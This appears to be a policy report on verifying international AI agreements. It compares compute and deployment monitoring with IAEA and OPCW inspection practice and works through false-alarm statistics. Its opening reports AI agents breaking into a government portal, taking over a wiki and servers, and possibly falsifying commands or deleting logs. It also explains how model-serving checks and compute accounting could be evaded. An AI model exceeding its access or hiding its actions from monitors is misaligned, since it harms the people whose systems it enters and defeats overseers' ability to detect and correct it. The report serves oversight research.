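On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used documents tabled in parliament to establish what happened next:

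- By 12 August, 54 days after the breach, OpenAI had recorded it internally, following a review of billions of past runs.
- On 10 September, 29 days later, OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare.
- Nine days after the email, the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach.

The email alone took 83 days, longer than the 69-day training run in the earlier example. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and objected to the company's use of a mailbox meant for tip-offs from the public (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

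A treaty could shorten the last two parts of the delay by requiring states to pass on a report within, say, 72 hours of discovering an incident, and by naming an office in each country to receive it. This would not shorten the first 54 days, and a deadline that starts at discovery gives a company some reason not to look for incidents. The treaty would therefore also have to require monitoring that finds incidents promptly.

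Outsiders may have to find some incidents themselves. Nolan (2026) reported another case, in which OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and the company confirmed it only after Reuters published a story about it. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, preferably by independent researchers.

### Monitoring a deployment limit

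A treaty might allow a state to use only models that have passed certain tests, or limit how much computing power it uses to run models. Amodo, the engineering firm behind the pilot described earlier, gives the example of a verifier checking a claim that the model running on particular chips, perhaps for internal AI research, is one that has passed agreed evaluations. A verifier could use four methods, and would probably need to combine them.

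| Method | What it measures | What can stay private | What engineers have piloted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running sampled outputs | Whether the tested model would have given the recorded answers | The model and users' text, if a secure computer reports only whether they match | Amodo's pilot, with no results yet |
| Tamper-evident logs | What the operator recorded, and whether anyone changed it later | All entries except those the verifier samples | Some of the necessary security features are common in chips; the full system is not ready |
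| Network taps | Data passing between chips, or in and out of the building | Content, if the taps keep only fingerprints | Part of Amodo's pilot |
| Counting compute | How much calculation the chips did in total | All content | The power experiments described earlier, mostly on single chips |

To let a verifier check which model is being served, the operator records each prompt, the settings, the random numbers and the answer. The verifier gives a random sample of these inputs to the model that passed the tests and compares the answers. As with re-run training steps, a sample of 300 would probably be enough to expose a state that substituted another model for 1% of the answers.

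This check takes little computation. Passing 1,000 tokens through the 200-billion-parameter example model takes 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or one second of one chip's time at the speed used earlier. The whole sample would take about five minutes of chip time, though the model would have to be split across several chips to fit in memory. Amodo's pilot uses a method called DiFR, which allows for the numerical noise described earlier. But tolerating larger differences makes it easier to pass off a slightly altered model as the original.

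Checking that answers match would not have revealed the missing safeguards in July, because GPT-5.6 Sol gives the same answer to a given input with or without a separate filter, unless the filter intervenes. The verifier would also have to run the declared filter on each sampled prompt and check that it would have allowed the prompt.

Sampling also works only if the log is complete and genuine. In one common design for tamper-evident logs, each entry contains a fingerprint of the entry before it, so changing an old entry alters every later fingerprint. If the operator sends the newest fingerprint to the verifier every minute, nobody can later rewrite the log unnoticed. Such a log would have settled METR's doubts about whether agents had deleted messages, but it would not have exposed the fake commands, because those entries were already false when the system recorded them.

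Baker and colleagues propose using the chips' own security features to keep the records, which should make the records harder to falsify. The unsolved problems they listed in 2025 included openly publishing and thoroughly vetting designs for these features, and getting those designs into leading chips.

The network taps described earlier can reveal traffic that the operator left out of the log. In July, a tap on the external connection would have recorded the agents' internet traffic, even though it went through a server they had permission to use. But the agents' messages to one another mostly stayed inside OpenAI's systems, as do requests from a company's own researchers, so monitoring internal deployment also requires taps inside the data centre. Proving from the traffic between chips that the chips did only the declared work is another problem that Baker and colleagues considered unsolved.

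Counting compute limits how many copies of a model a state can run and for how long, whatever the copies are doing. Suppose a state declares 1,000 chips that run the example model and process 50 billion tokens a day. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes:

2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹⁰) = 2 × 10²² FLOP a day

At the speed assumed for training, the chips could perform about 3.5 × 10²² FLOP a day. If a secret training run used the difference between this and the declared work, it would take 69 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training. The gap may also have an innocent explanation, since chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text than when they train. To tell which is true, the verifier needs a good estimate of how efficiently the declared work should run, which Baker and colleagues also list as a subject for research.

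### Findings that lapse

A certificate that lasts for a year is misleading if a model's circumstances can change overnight. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. A finding about hacking ability might apply only to one set of weights, used with named tools and filters, within limits on tokens per task and number of copies. If the developer removed a filter, the finding would lapse that day, even if the next inspection was months away.

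One recommendation is to check things more often if they can change quickly. Auditors would periodically examine slow-moving matters, such as a company's governance and safety culture, in depth. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Automated monitoring would continuously cover things that can change within hours, such as a model's settings and its responses to users.

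If such a scheme had been in force at OpenAI, the server takeover that staff found on 5 July would have triggered a review. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days later, before its incident response leaders understood the significance of the message board. A review might have missed the board's significance too, but it would have given outsiders a reason to ask, before the tests restarted, what the agents had been doing.

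Commercial developers adjust their products constantly, so if every small change cancelled an evaluation's findings, few findings would last long enough to be useful. The treaty parties would need to agree beforehand which changes matter. They could allow routine changes after a short automated test and require a full evaluation after further training or the removal of a safeguard.

### What constant monitoring costs

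METR's $400,000 in credits comes to about $300 per transcript. At that rate, studying 20,000 agents, for about a week of testing at one company, would cost roughly $6 million. Routine monitoring should be much cheaper because it does not require reconstructing a complicated plot, but somebody still has to deal with the alarms. With a false-alarm rate of one in a million, a billion runs would produce 1,000 false alarms.

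Developers now have their own reasons to pay for some of this monitoring. OpenAI is extending its automated monitoring of chains of thought and aims to cover every model connected to tools. Its target is to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and it expects them to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is for an attack the company had already studied, so it is weak evidence of how the system would handle a new one. Still, a verifier that could confirm such a system was running would not have to read everything itself.

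Intrusiveness may be harder to overcome than cost. OpenAI let METR publish only 30 verbatim excerpts of its agents' reasoning, because it regarded the material as intellectual property. The company seems very unlikely to send a continuous stream of such material to Chinese inspectors. Unlike monitoring a training run, monitoring public products also involves millions of people's private conversations. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power among those who run it. They suggest limiting verification to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

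States could reasonably accept constant checks on things that reveal little, such as fingerprints of the model, its settings and its filters, and daily totals of compute. Secure computers could examine small samples of the content. Investigators would see full transcripts only after a serious incident. The AI institute in the developer's country could read them first, though a rival state would have to trust its account.

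## What arms control inspectorates have done about concealment

Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors have worked for decades in states that might be hiding something from them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep their civilian nuclear material out of weapons, does more of this work than any other inspectorate. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,150 inspections and other field checks at over 1,380 places. The work consists largely of counting, weighing, sealing and comparing records, and much of it would be unfamiliar to people who test AI models.

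### Counting nuclear material

States declare their nuclear material and the plants that hold it. At a plant that handles loose material, such as powder or gas, the operator takes stock at intervals and works out how much is missing:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 900 kg and ships 850 kg. It should have 450 kg left, but the operator finds 447 kg. Powder sticks inside pipes and no scale is perfect, so the missing 3 kg may have an innocent explanation. Inspectors take their own measurements and calculate whether ordinary error could explain the gap.

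The IAEA judges losses against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount a state would need to make one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Verification*, the agency had 230,754 significant quantities under safeguards in 2022.

A detection goal specifies a quantity of nuclear material, a deadline for detecting its loss, and the probability of detecting it by then. In July 2025 the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that it aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month. Inspectors have often aimed for a 90% chance of detection.

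These numbers determine how much checking the inspectors have to do. Imagine a store of 1,000 containers, each holding highly enriched uranium with 1 kg of uranium-235. To get 25 kg, a state could empty 25 containers. For a 90% chance of opening at least one of the empty ones, inspectors would have to check about:

1,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/25)) ≈ 88 containers

The state might instead take 5% from each of 500 containers, which a rough check would miss. But half the containers would then be short, so four precise measurements would have a 94% chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors therefore combine many rough checks with a few precise ones.

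A compute treaty could set a goal of the same form, such as a 90% chance of detecting an undeclared run of 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days. In the earlier example of a state with 100,000 declared chips, a run of that size would occupy about 9,600 chips for all 30 days. Using the random checks described earlier, inspectors could meet the goal by examining the records of 23 chips, provided the records were genuine.

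Accounting works less well at large plants. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it only to within 1%, 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, could go missing within the measurement error. Compute accounts are currently even less precise. In the best case from the power-meter research described earlier, hidden work could still equal 5.9% of a machine's declared capacity.

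### Seals, cameras and swipe samples

Inspectors cannot recount everything every month, so they try to preserve what they learned on their last visit. After checking a container, they close it with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it, and they use cameras to monitor the places where material could move. If the seal is intact and the footage shows nothing unusual, the old count is still valid. In 2023 the IAEA verified 26,000 seals, maintained 1,376 cameras and spent 14,302 days in the field.

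Much of the IAEA's monitoring equipment sends its data straight to the agency's offices. *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) puts the reliability of the agency's cameras, electronic seals and unattended monitors above 99.9%. Reliability matters because a state could blame a gap in the data on faulty equipment. The experimental meters and taps for data centres have no comparable track record in the field.

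Inspectors also compare each plant with the design the state submitted, according to NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear security. An extra pipe could let the operator remove material before anyone weighs it. According to Georgia Tech, some visits are unannounced, which leaves little time to hide such changes.

Environmental samples can reveal undeclared nuclear work. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and laboratories search the cloth for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. The mix of isotopes in a particle can show whether someone enriched the material, and how far.

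Uranium traces last a long time. The IAEA (2024) concluded that Iran had processed uranium at an undeclared plant at Varamin between 1999 and 2003. Most of the buildings were demolished in 2004, but samples that inspectors took in August 2020 still contained man-made uranium particles. The IAEA also found such particles at two other undeclared sites, although Iran had tried to clean up the locations.

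A mistaken laboratory result could lead to a false accusation, so the agency does not rely on one laboratory. Its network includes 26 qualified laboratories, some of them in China, Russia and the United States, and it regularly has them analyse comparable samples to see whether their results agree.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

Before 1991, inspectors mostly checked the material and plants that states had declared. They regularly inspected Iraq's declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre near Baghdad, and found no serious problems in Iraq's accounts of them. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings on the same site.

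After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council greatly expanded inspectors' powers by requiring the country to open any site they chose. In June 1991 a team photographed trucks removing large equipment from a military base. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots, but the inspectors kept the pictures. The trucks were carrying parts of calutrons, which use powerful magnets to enrich uranium. The United States had used calutrons in the Second World War and then largely abandoned them as inefficient, and few analysts had expected Iraq to choose such old technology. An AI verifier could make the same mistake by looking only for large clusters of the newest chips.

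The inspectors' methods were reasonable for checking declared material but gave them little chance of finding a separate programme. In 1992 the IAEA's board confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections at undeclared sites. The board also asked states to submit the design of a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. The old rule had normally required the design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

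The agency then drew up the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that its board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including certain research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit places other than the declared plants, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take swipe samples there. By June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had a protocol in force.

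Analysts at headquarters now also study satellite images, trade records and publications. They begin with the ways a particular state could obtain material for a bomb. The state might take fuel from a declared reactor, misuse a declared enrichment plant, or build a secret one. For each route, the analysts list the steps and estimate how long they would take. Experts from member states helped the IAEA define a model secret plant, with standard processing times, so the estimates are consistent between countries. Routes a state could complete within two years, especially those involving the most sensitive material, get the highest detection goals. By mid-2025 the agency had used the latest version of this method for 45 states.

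A similar analysis for AI would list the ways a state could obtain a forbidden model, such as diverting declared chips, building a hidden data centre, renting chips abroad or stealing a finished model. AI institutes could estimate how much computing power and expertise each route requires. None has published such an analysis of a country.

The IAEA's annual findings reflect the difference between a state's declarations being correct and being complete. According to JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in 2024, and 75 of them received the broad conclusion that all their nuclear material remained in peaceful use. Another 61 received only the narrower conclusion that their declared material did, because the IAEA was still assessing whether they had anything undeclared. None of the 45 states without a protocol received the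 broad conclusion. An AI institute that tests the models a developer supplies could support at most the narrower kind of finding.

Even the improved methods do not find everything. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies for AI policymakers, recounts that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Defectors revealed the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, which broke a treaty that had no inspectors. In both cases the first public evidence came from people, which supports the proposals described earlier for whistleblower programmes in AI verification. However, any list of such cases leaves out programmes that stayed secret.

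### Iran after inspectors lost access

Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2021. The agency withdrew its inspectors in June 2025, after Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites. Some later returned, but further attacks in February 2026 stopped their work again.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026) states that the only site its inspectors had visited in Iran during the reporting period was the Bushehr nuclear power plant. They could not confirm the size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium, or even the precise location of one enrichment plant that Iran had declared. Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but not what the vehicles were carrying.

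Before the first attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. In significant quantities, that is about:

440.9 × 0.6 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6

The agency's goal is to detect the loss of one such quantity within a month, but there were more than ten that it had been unable to check on for nearly a year.

An interim agreement between the United States and Iran in June 2026 raised hopes of renewed inspections, although Iran said it had no plans to allow them yet. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said inspectors would first check whether their seals were intact and whether any material was missing (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). If the seals were intact, the inspectors could quickly recover much of the knowledge they had lost. If the seals were broken, they could still weigh whatever uranium they found.

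A verifier that lost access to a data centre would be in a worse position, because computing capacity cannot be stored. Chips that secretly trained a model last month look the same today as chips that sat idle. The verifier could recount the chips, but to find out what they had done during the gap, it would have to rely on records that the state had controlled in the meantime.

### Confirming one fact and protecting the rest

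States accept inspections more readily if they can protect unrelated secrets. Under managed access, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers before inspectors enter a room. It may also limit them to a few rooms, which they choose at random. If these restrictions keep the inspectors from resolving their concern, the host is expected to offer another way to resolve it.

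The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, but the factory in Votkinsk that had made it could still make the SS-25, a permitted missile with a very similar first stage. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari's *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* describes how about thirty American inspectors lived beside the factory for thirteen years and checked every truck that left. They measured the missile canisters, opened a few each year, and used an X-ray machine to check the size of the part that differed between the two missiles. They could then tell which missile was inside without seeing its full design. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch on an American factory in Utah.

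The inspectors at the gate could not have seen missiles leaving a factory elsewhere. Each side used satellites and other national intelligence to look for such missiles, and the treaty forbade interfering with that monitoring.

Warheads are harder to inspect than missiles because measuring their radiation can reveal design secrets. Under New START, the US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, the host country could cover a missile's warheads, and inspectors counted the covered objects. To confirm that a container holds a warhead, inspectors would need to measure its radiation.

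An information barrier is a device that takes a measurement but hides the details from inspectors. A detector reads the radiation, and a sealed computer compares the readings with agreed criteria, such as whether the object contains plutonium and whether the amount exceeds a threshold. The inspectors see only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked together on such devices between 1996 and 2002, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype.

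The host needs to know that the device will not leak the measurements, and the inspectors need to know that nobody has rigged it to show a pass. One solution is to build several identical devices and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take away and dismantle. But no treaty has yet used an information barrier to confirm warheads.

The sealed chip environments described earlier use the same idea. The British and Singaporean AI institutes have some relevant experience from pilots that protected both the model and the test questions. However, nobody can dismantle an advanced chip and check its billions of tiny components by eye, so the device would be harder to trust than a simple radiation detector.

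### A chemical weapons inspection in Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, during its civil war, and declared 23 sites. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visited 21 of them within about a month, but the other two were too dangerous to reach. They checked one of these, near Aleppo, by giving Syrian personnel sealed cameras that recorded the time and location. The inspectors authenticated the footage, which confirmed Syria's statement that it had abandoned the site long before.

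This arrangement resembles what engineers hope to achieve with tamper-evident meters in data centres, where the verifier has to trust a device held by the inspected party. The arrangement worked for a simple question about a named building, but Syria's declaration was incomplete. Inspectors later found traces of nerve agents at a military research site that Syria had not declared, and Syria had to amend its declaration repeatedly. The OPCW suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, according to Wasil's *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (2024).

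The convention has a stronger tool for undeclared sites, the challenge inspection. A state that suspects another can request one at 12 hours' notice, and the suspected state cannot refuse. Yet no state requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute this partly to the political consequences of accusing a country with a powerful ally. They propose that unusual readings from compute monitoring should trigger an AI inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. The false-alarm rates in the sensor experiments would then matter even more, because every false alarm could send inspectors to an honest state.

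### Two systematic comparisons with AI

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the IAEA's tools one at a time, whereas most arguments about an "IAEA for AI" compare whole institutions. It groups the tools by whether the information comes from the state, from inspectors or from other sources, and looks for counterparts in model development and compute. It then assesses how technically difficult each counterpart would be, how much international cooperation it would need, who would be likely to support it and how soon it could start.

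The paper discusses three tools in detail:

- A database of public information rates highly because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Software tags each item by country and facility, and analysts then confirm or discard it.
- Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. States sometimes tell the IAEA more than they have to, such as details of uranium exports, and AI developers already publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks.
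- A full hardware inventory of each data centre rates low because it requires an authority that can demand one. It would list the chips, servers, memory and networking and cooling equipment, and would remain confidential.

These ratings measure how easily somebody could introduce a tool, not how well it would catch a cheat. A state could leave a secret project out of its voluntary reports, but a compulsory inventory that inspectors could check would make the project much harder to hide. Krawec also recognises that the IAEA's strength comes from comparing sources, which an assessment of single tools cannot fully measure. For example, a news report of a large chip purchase is much more useful if inspectors can check whether the chips appear in the inventory.

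In a June 2026 article for Uppsala University, Andersson Sundén and colleagues statistically compared three kinds of arms control inspectors: those the parties send to each other, those of an organisation the treaty creates, and those borrowed from an existing organisation. Their database covered 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

| Finding | Bilateral treaties | Multilateral treaties |
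|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms using the parties' own inspectors | 95% | About half |
| Mechanisms using an organisation's inspectors | 4.9% | 47.4% |
| Clauses protecting satellites and other national monitoring from interference | 10 | 0 |
| Clauses prohibiting concealment | 7 | 0 |

Inspectors from organisations also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as the treaty parties' own inspectors did. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore recommend a new multilateral organisation that would monitor compute continuously, using data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, and send inspectors when something looked wrong.

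The counts cover what negotiators wrote into treaties, not which mechanisms caught violations. Some counts are also small, since 4.9% of the bilateral mechanisms can be only a handful. The first serious AI treaty might well be between the United States and China alone, in which case the historical pattern suggests it would use national inspectors.

The US On-Site Inspection Agency could give AI institutes a different model to follow. The United States created it in 1988 to carry out the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. According to Wasil and colleagues, the agency trained American inspectors, organised their visits abroad and escorted foreign inspectors around American sites. CAISI or a Chinese counterpart might do the escorting well, because it would know its own country's developers and which of their secrets needed protection. It would need many new skills to inspect the other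 country's data centres.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) divides methods for finding unauthorised training or data centres into three groups: those that need little or no help from the suspected state, those that require its permission, and those that require rules about advanced hardware. AI institutes' testing arrangements most resemble the second group, since they depend on the developer's consent.

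The table compares the inspectorates' tools with what AI institutes have publicly done.

| Inspectorates' tool | Nearest AI equivalent | Does an AI institute do it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Material accounts | Accounts of chips and compute | No; the EU's AI Office can demand figures for individual models |
| Seals and cameras | Tamper-evident meters and network taps | No; engineers are running pilots |
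| Design checks | Comparing a data centre's equipment and wiring with its declared plans | No |
| Unannounced visits | Surprise inspections of data centres | No |
| Swipe samples | No close equivalent; power use and heat reveal only current activity | No |
| Public-source database | Tracking chips and data centres from public records | No; the private group Epoch AI does some of this |
| Tips from insiders | Protected channels for whistleblowers | Yes, at the EU's AI Office |
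| Comparing laboratories | Several institutes testing the same model | Yes, in the international Network's joint exercises |
| Managed access | Supervised work on a developer's premises | Not for data-centre inspections |
| Information barriers | Sealed chips that release only a test result | Yes, in pilots |

The AI institutes most closely resemble the IAEA's laboratories, which analyse the samples they receive and compare their methods with other laboratories'. An inspectorate needs such laboratories, but somebody else has to decide where to look and collect the samples.

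Governments could prepare for this work before they have a treaty. The IAEA encourages nuclear companies to plan for inspections while designing a plant, because adding equipment later is expensive, as Madden explains in *Viewpoint*. Data-centre builders could similarly leave room for meters between the power supply and the chips, and for taps on the network cables. AI institutes could help write the specifications, though they would need advice from electrical and network engineers.

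### Where the comparison with nuclear material fails

Nuclear accounting works because material cannot be in two places at once. Stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves the store 8 kg short, but copying a model leaves the original where it was, so every inventory still balances. A seal could show that nobody had removed a storage drive, but not that nobody had copied its contents over a network. Accounting is therefore much better suited to chips than to models.

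Chips are easier to count than nuclear material. Inspectors can give every chip a serial number, whereas nuclear material in powder form leaves residues in pipes, and no two measurements of it quite agree. But knowing where a chip is does not establish how it is being used. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the same cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, while sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use.

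Nuclear technology, like AI chips, has many lawful uses, so the difference between them is partly one of degree. But inspectors can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to less than 5%, so inspectors would immediately question a stock at 60%. A chip, however, can switch from lawful work to a forbidden training run within minutes, without any physical change.

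Computation also leaves nothing comparable to the particles at Varamin. Its heat disperses, and the state can erase its logs. Purchase records, witnesses and the trained model may survive, but inspectors would have to find them. An AI verifier would therefore depend on monitoring the work while it happens much more than a nuclear verifier does.

Inspection procedures also go out of date faster in AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical weapons inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, while AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months. A detection goal set in FLOP would need regular revision, like the compute caps discussed earlier, whereas a nuclear significant quantity has a physical basis that changes little.

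The comparison also works better for rules on large data centres, which have fixed addresses as nuclear plants do, than for rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Inspectors would have to examine these devices one by one, in places that armed forces are reluctant to open. Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules on them to face severe political difficulties.

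## Evidence, error rates and disputes when a state is accused

The power meter in the first example recorded 150 days of heavy use, but the state had declared 60. To conclude from an anomaly like this that a state has cheated, the verifier needs procedures as well as instruments, and most of those procedures come from law and diplomacy.

The parties need a standard of proof for how sure inspectors must be before they report a violation. They also need a chain of custody, a record of who has held each piece of evidence, so that the accused state cannot plausibly claim the readings were altered. That state should have a right of reply, which means it sees enough of the evidence to answer it and its answer is weighed. Another team should be able to repeat the measurement. Whoever decides whether the state broke the treaty should be separate from the people who collected the evidence and from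 the governments that made the accusation.

AI institutes have practised replication in joint testing exercises. They have had little reason to develop the other procedures, because a developer that disputes a test score is not being accused of a violation.

### How the IAEA reached a finding on Syria

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. The United States said it had been a secret nuclear reactor, and Syria said it had been a military missile site. Syria cleared and levelled the site within about seven weeks. It let inspectors in once, in June 2008, and then stopped cooperating on the question.

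The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) examines Syria's explanations one at a time. Syria said that uranium particles at the site came from the Israeli missiles, but the agency judged this improbable from the particles' form and distribution. Syria also said that the pumps on the river supplied a civilian water treatment plant 5 kilometres away. The agency found that the pumps had been connected to the destroyed building, and that Syria had laid a pipe to the plant only after the bombing. The agency also reported weaknesses in its own evidence. The graphite particles were too small to test for the purity that reactors need, and the stainless steel could have had other uses.

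The agency's wording varied with the strength of its evidence. The last row of the table comes from its September 2026 report, as quoted in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026).

| Wording | Subject | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| "unable to provide any assessment" | Three other sites with alleged links to the building | Too little information, and no access |
| "cannot exclude the possibility" | Whether Syria bought barite, a mineral used in radiation shielding, for nuclear buildings | Shipping papers that contradicted Syria's explanation |
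| "not inconsistent with" | Syria's account of uranium traces at a small research reactor | Samples that fitted the account |
| "very likely" | That the destroyed building was a reactor | Images, site layout and samples, after one visit to the cleared site |
| "able to establish" | That Syria's former government had failed to report the reactor | Full access under a new government |

None of these phrases has a percentage attached. A footnote in the 2011 report explains that absolute proof that a state has complied or cheated is impossible, so the agency must draw "reasonable" inferences from everything it knows. Investigators at the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, used their own phrase in April 2020, when they found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine at the town of Ltamenah in 2017.

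In June 2011 the IAEA's board of member states found Syria in noncompliance by a margin of nearly three to one, with Russia and China voting against and many states abstaining. Hibbs (2011), in *The IAEA and Syria*, reported that some non-aligned states thought the agency's phrase "very likely" was too weak to support the finding. The agency had told them that its experts were virtually certain and that cautious lawyers had added the qualification.

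Hibbs also blamed the lack of an agreed definition of noncompliance, which made it easier for governments to vote on political grounds. But he saw a risk in defining it too precisely, since a cheat could use the definition to work out what was safe to do. A violation would be easier to define in an AI treaty with a compute cap, but the parties would still have to specify how strong the evidence must be.

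The case closed only after Syria's government fell in late 2024. Davenport (2026) reports in *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* that the new authorities wrote to the agency in July 2026 about nuclear material they had found. Inspectors visited in August and confirmed about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes in fuel rods. Zappei (2026) reports in *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor': IAEA* that excavation at Dair Alzour had also uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor.

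The 2011 judgement was therefore right, but the agency needed 15 years and a change of government to confirm it. It could do so because pipes and uranium were still in the ground, whereas a secret training run would have left no such physical evidence.

### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, announced that the United States had physical evidence that the Soviet Union's allies were using fungal poisons in Southeast Asia. Using them would have broken two treaties. Refugees from Laos, most of them Hmong, had described aircraft spraying a yellow liquid that fell like rain and made people bleed and vomit.

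In *Yellow Rain*, Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson (1987) used declassified documents to trace the evidence behind this speech. The evidence was one laboratory's analysis of one leaf and stem from Cambodia. A Thai army officer had given the plant material to an American embassy official, and its exact origin was unclear. An army laboratory divided it up, and a contractor passed one portion to a laboratory at the University of Minnesota. Someone had noted mould on that portion, and moulds produce these poisons naturally. Army intelligence staff thought it "ill-advised" to publish an unconfirmed result, but the State Department wanted to announce it for maximum effect.

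Later attempts at replication did not support the accusation. The US Army's laboratory took until October 1982 to develop a method it considered reliable. It then tested more than 80 samples from the region and found none of the poisons, even in a powder where the Minnesota laboratory had reported relatively large amounts a year earlier. Meanwhile, a British government scientist had examined some yellow rain under an ordinary microscope and found that it was almost entirely pollen. The grains were empty husks, like those in the droppings of wild honeybees. In 1984 researchers in Thailand watched bees cover an acre or more with yellow spots while flying too high for most people to notice.

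US officials responded that the Soviets must have added the pollen on purpose. An accused state cannot disprove a theory that its accuser adjusts to fit each new result.

Some of those involved never accepted the bee explanation. Chester Mirocha, who had examined samples for the government at the University of Minnesota, told The Harvard Crimson that the leaves with poison on them had no yellow spots, so the bees were irrelevant. The Crimson also quoted a claim that control samples had contained no poison, but Distillations, a history of science magazine, reports that poison levels on the spotted leaves were not significantly higher than on other plants in the region. Tucker (2001), in *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*, noted that the United States had still not withdrawn the charge. According to ADST (2021), an oral history project on American diplomacy, the official who led the US investigation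 remained convinced the charge was true.

The pollen evidence is strong, and the original accusation rested on far too little evidence. The process was also flawed, because one government commissioned the analysis, judged the result and chose when to announce it. The UN General Assembly had voted in December 1980 for an international investigation, but Haig made the accusation before the investigators reported.

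An AI institute that reported a rival's violation from one sensor or one test would repeat this mistake. The Minnesota chemists may have been competent, but nobody had established how often their method gave a positive result on harmless leaves. A verifier would need to know how often its own equipment gives false positives.

### How many alarms would be false

Suppose a treaty covers 300 declared data centres, each with a power meter on its supply, and the verifier's software gives one verdict per site per day. An honest site sets off the alarm on 0.1% of days. One site secretly trains a model on 10 days of the year, and the software catches 87% of those days. These rates are based on the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, where 87% was the result against the best disguise they found. Over a year the verifier can expect:

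300 × 365 × 0.001 ≈ 110 false alarms

10 × 0.87 = 8.7 real alarms

8.7 ÷ (8.7 + 110) ≈ 7%

So about 93% of the alarms are false, even though the software is right about an honest site 99.9% of the time. Violations are so rare in this example that errors on honest days produce far more alarms than cheating does. About 31% of the honest sites would have at least one false alarm during the year. Under the automatic inspection proposal described earlier, each false alarm would send inspectors to an innocent operator.

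The daily verdict is an assumption. In the simulations, the 0.1% limit covered the whole monitoring period, so a verifier who never reset the software's running product would expect fewer than one false alarm a year from all 300 sites. But on a typical quiet day, that product would shrink by a factor of about 10²⁴. Training that began months later would take a very long time to overcome the decline, so the verifier has to reset the product regularly and accept more false alarms.

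The 0.1% false alarm rate is also uncertain, because the three alarms in 2,000 simulated honest days are by themselves consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.03% to 0.44%. At 0.03%, the 300 sites would produce about 34 false alarms a year, and 20% of all alarms would be real. At 0.44%, they would produce about 480 false alarms a year, and fewer than 2% of all alarms would be real.

A verifier could wait for a site to set off two alarms within ten days. If false alarms on different days were independent, only about one honest site a year would do this by chance. They probably would not be independent, because the overnight batch processing mentioned earlier could set off the alarm every night. Counting those alarms would make an innocent site look guiltier.

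### What a second check adds

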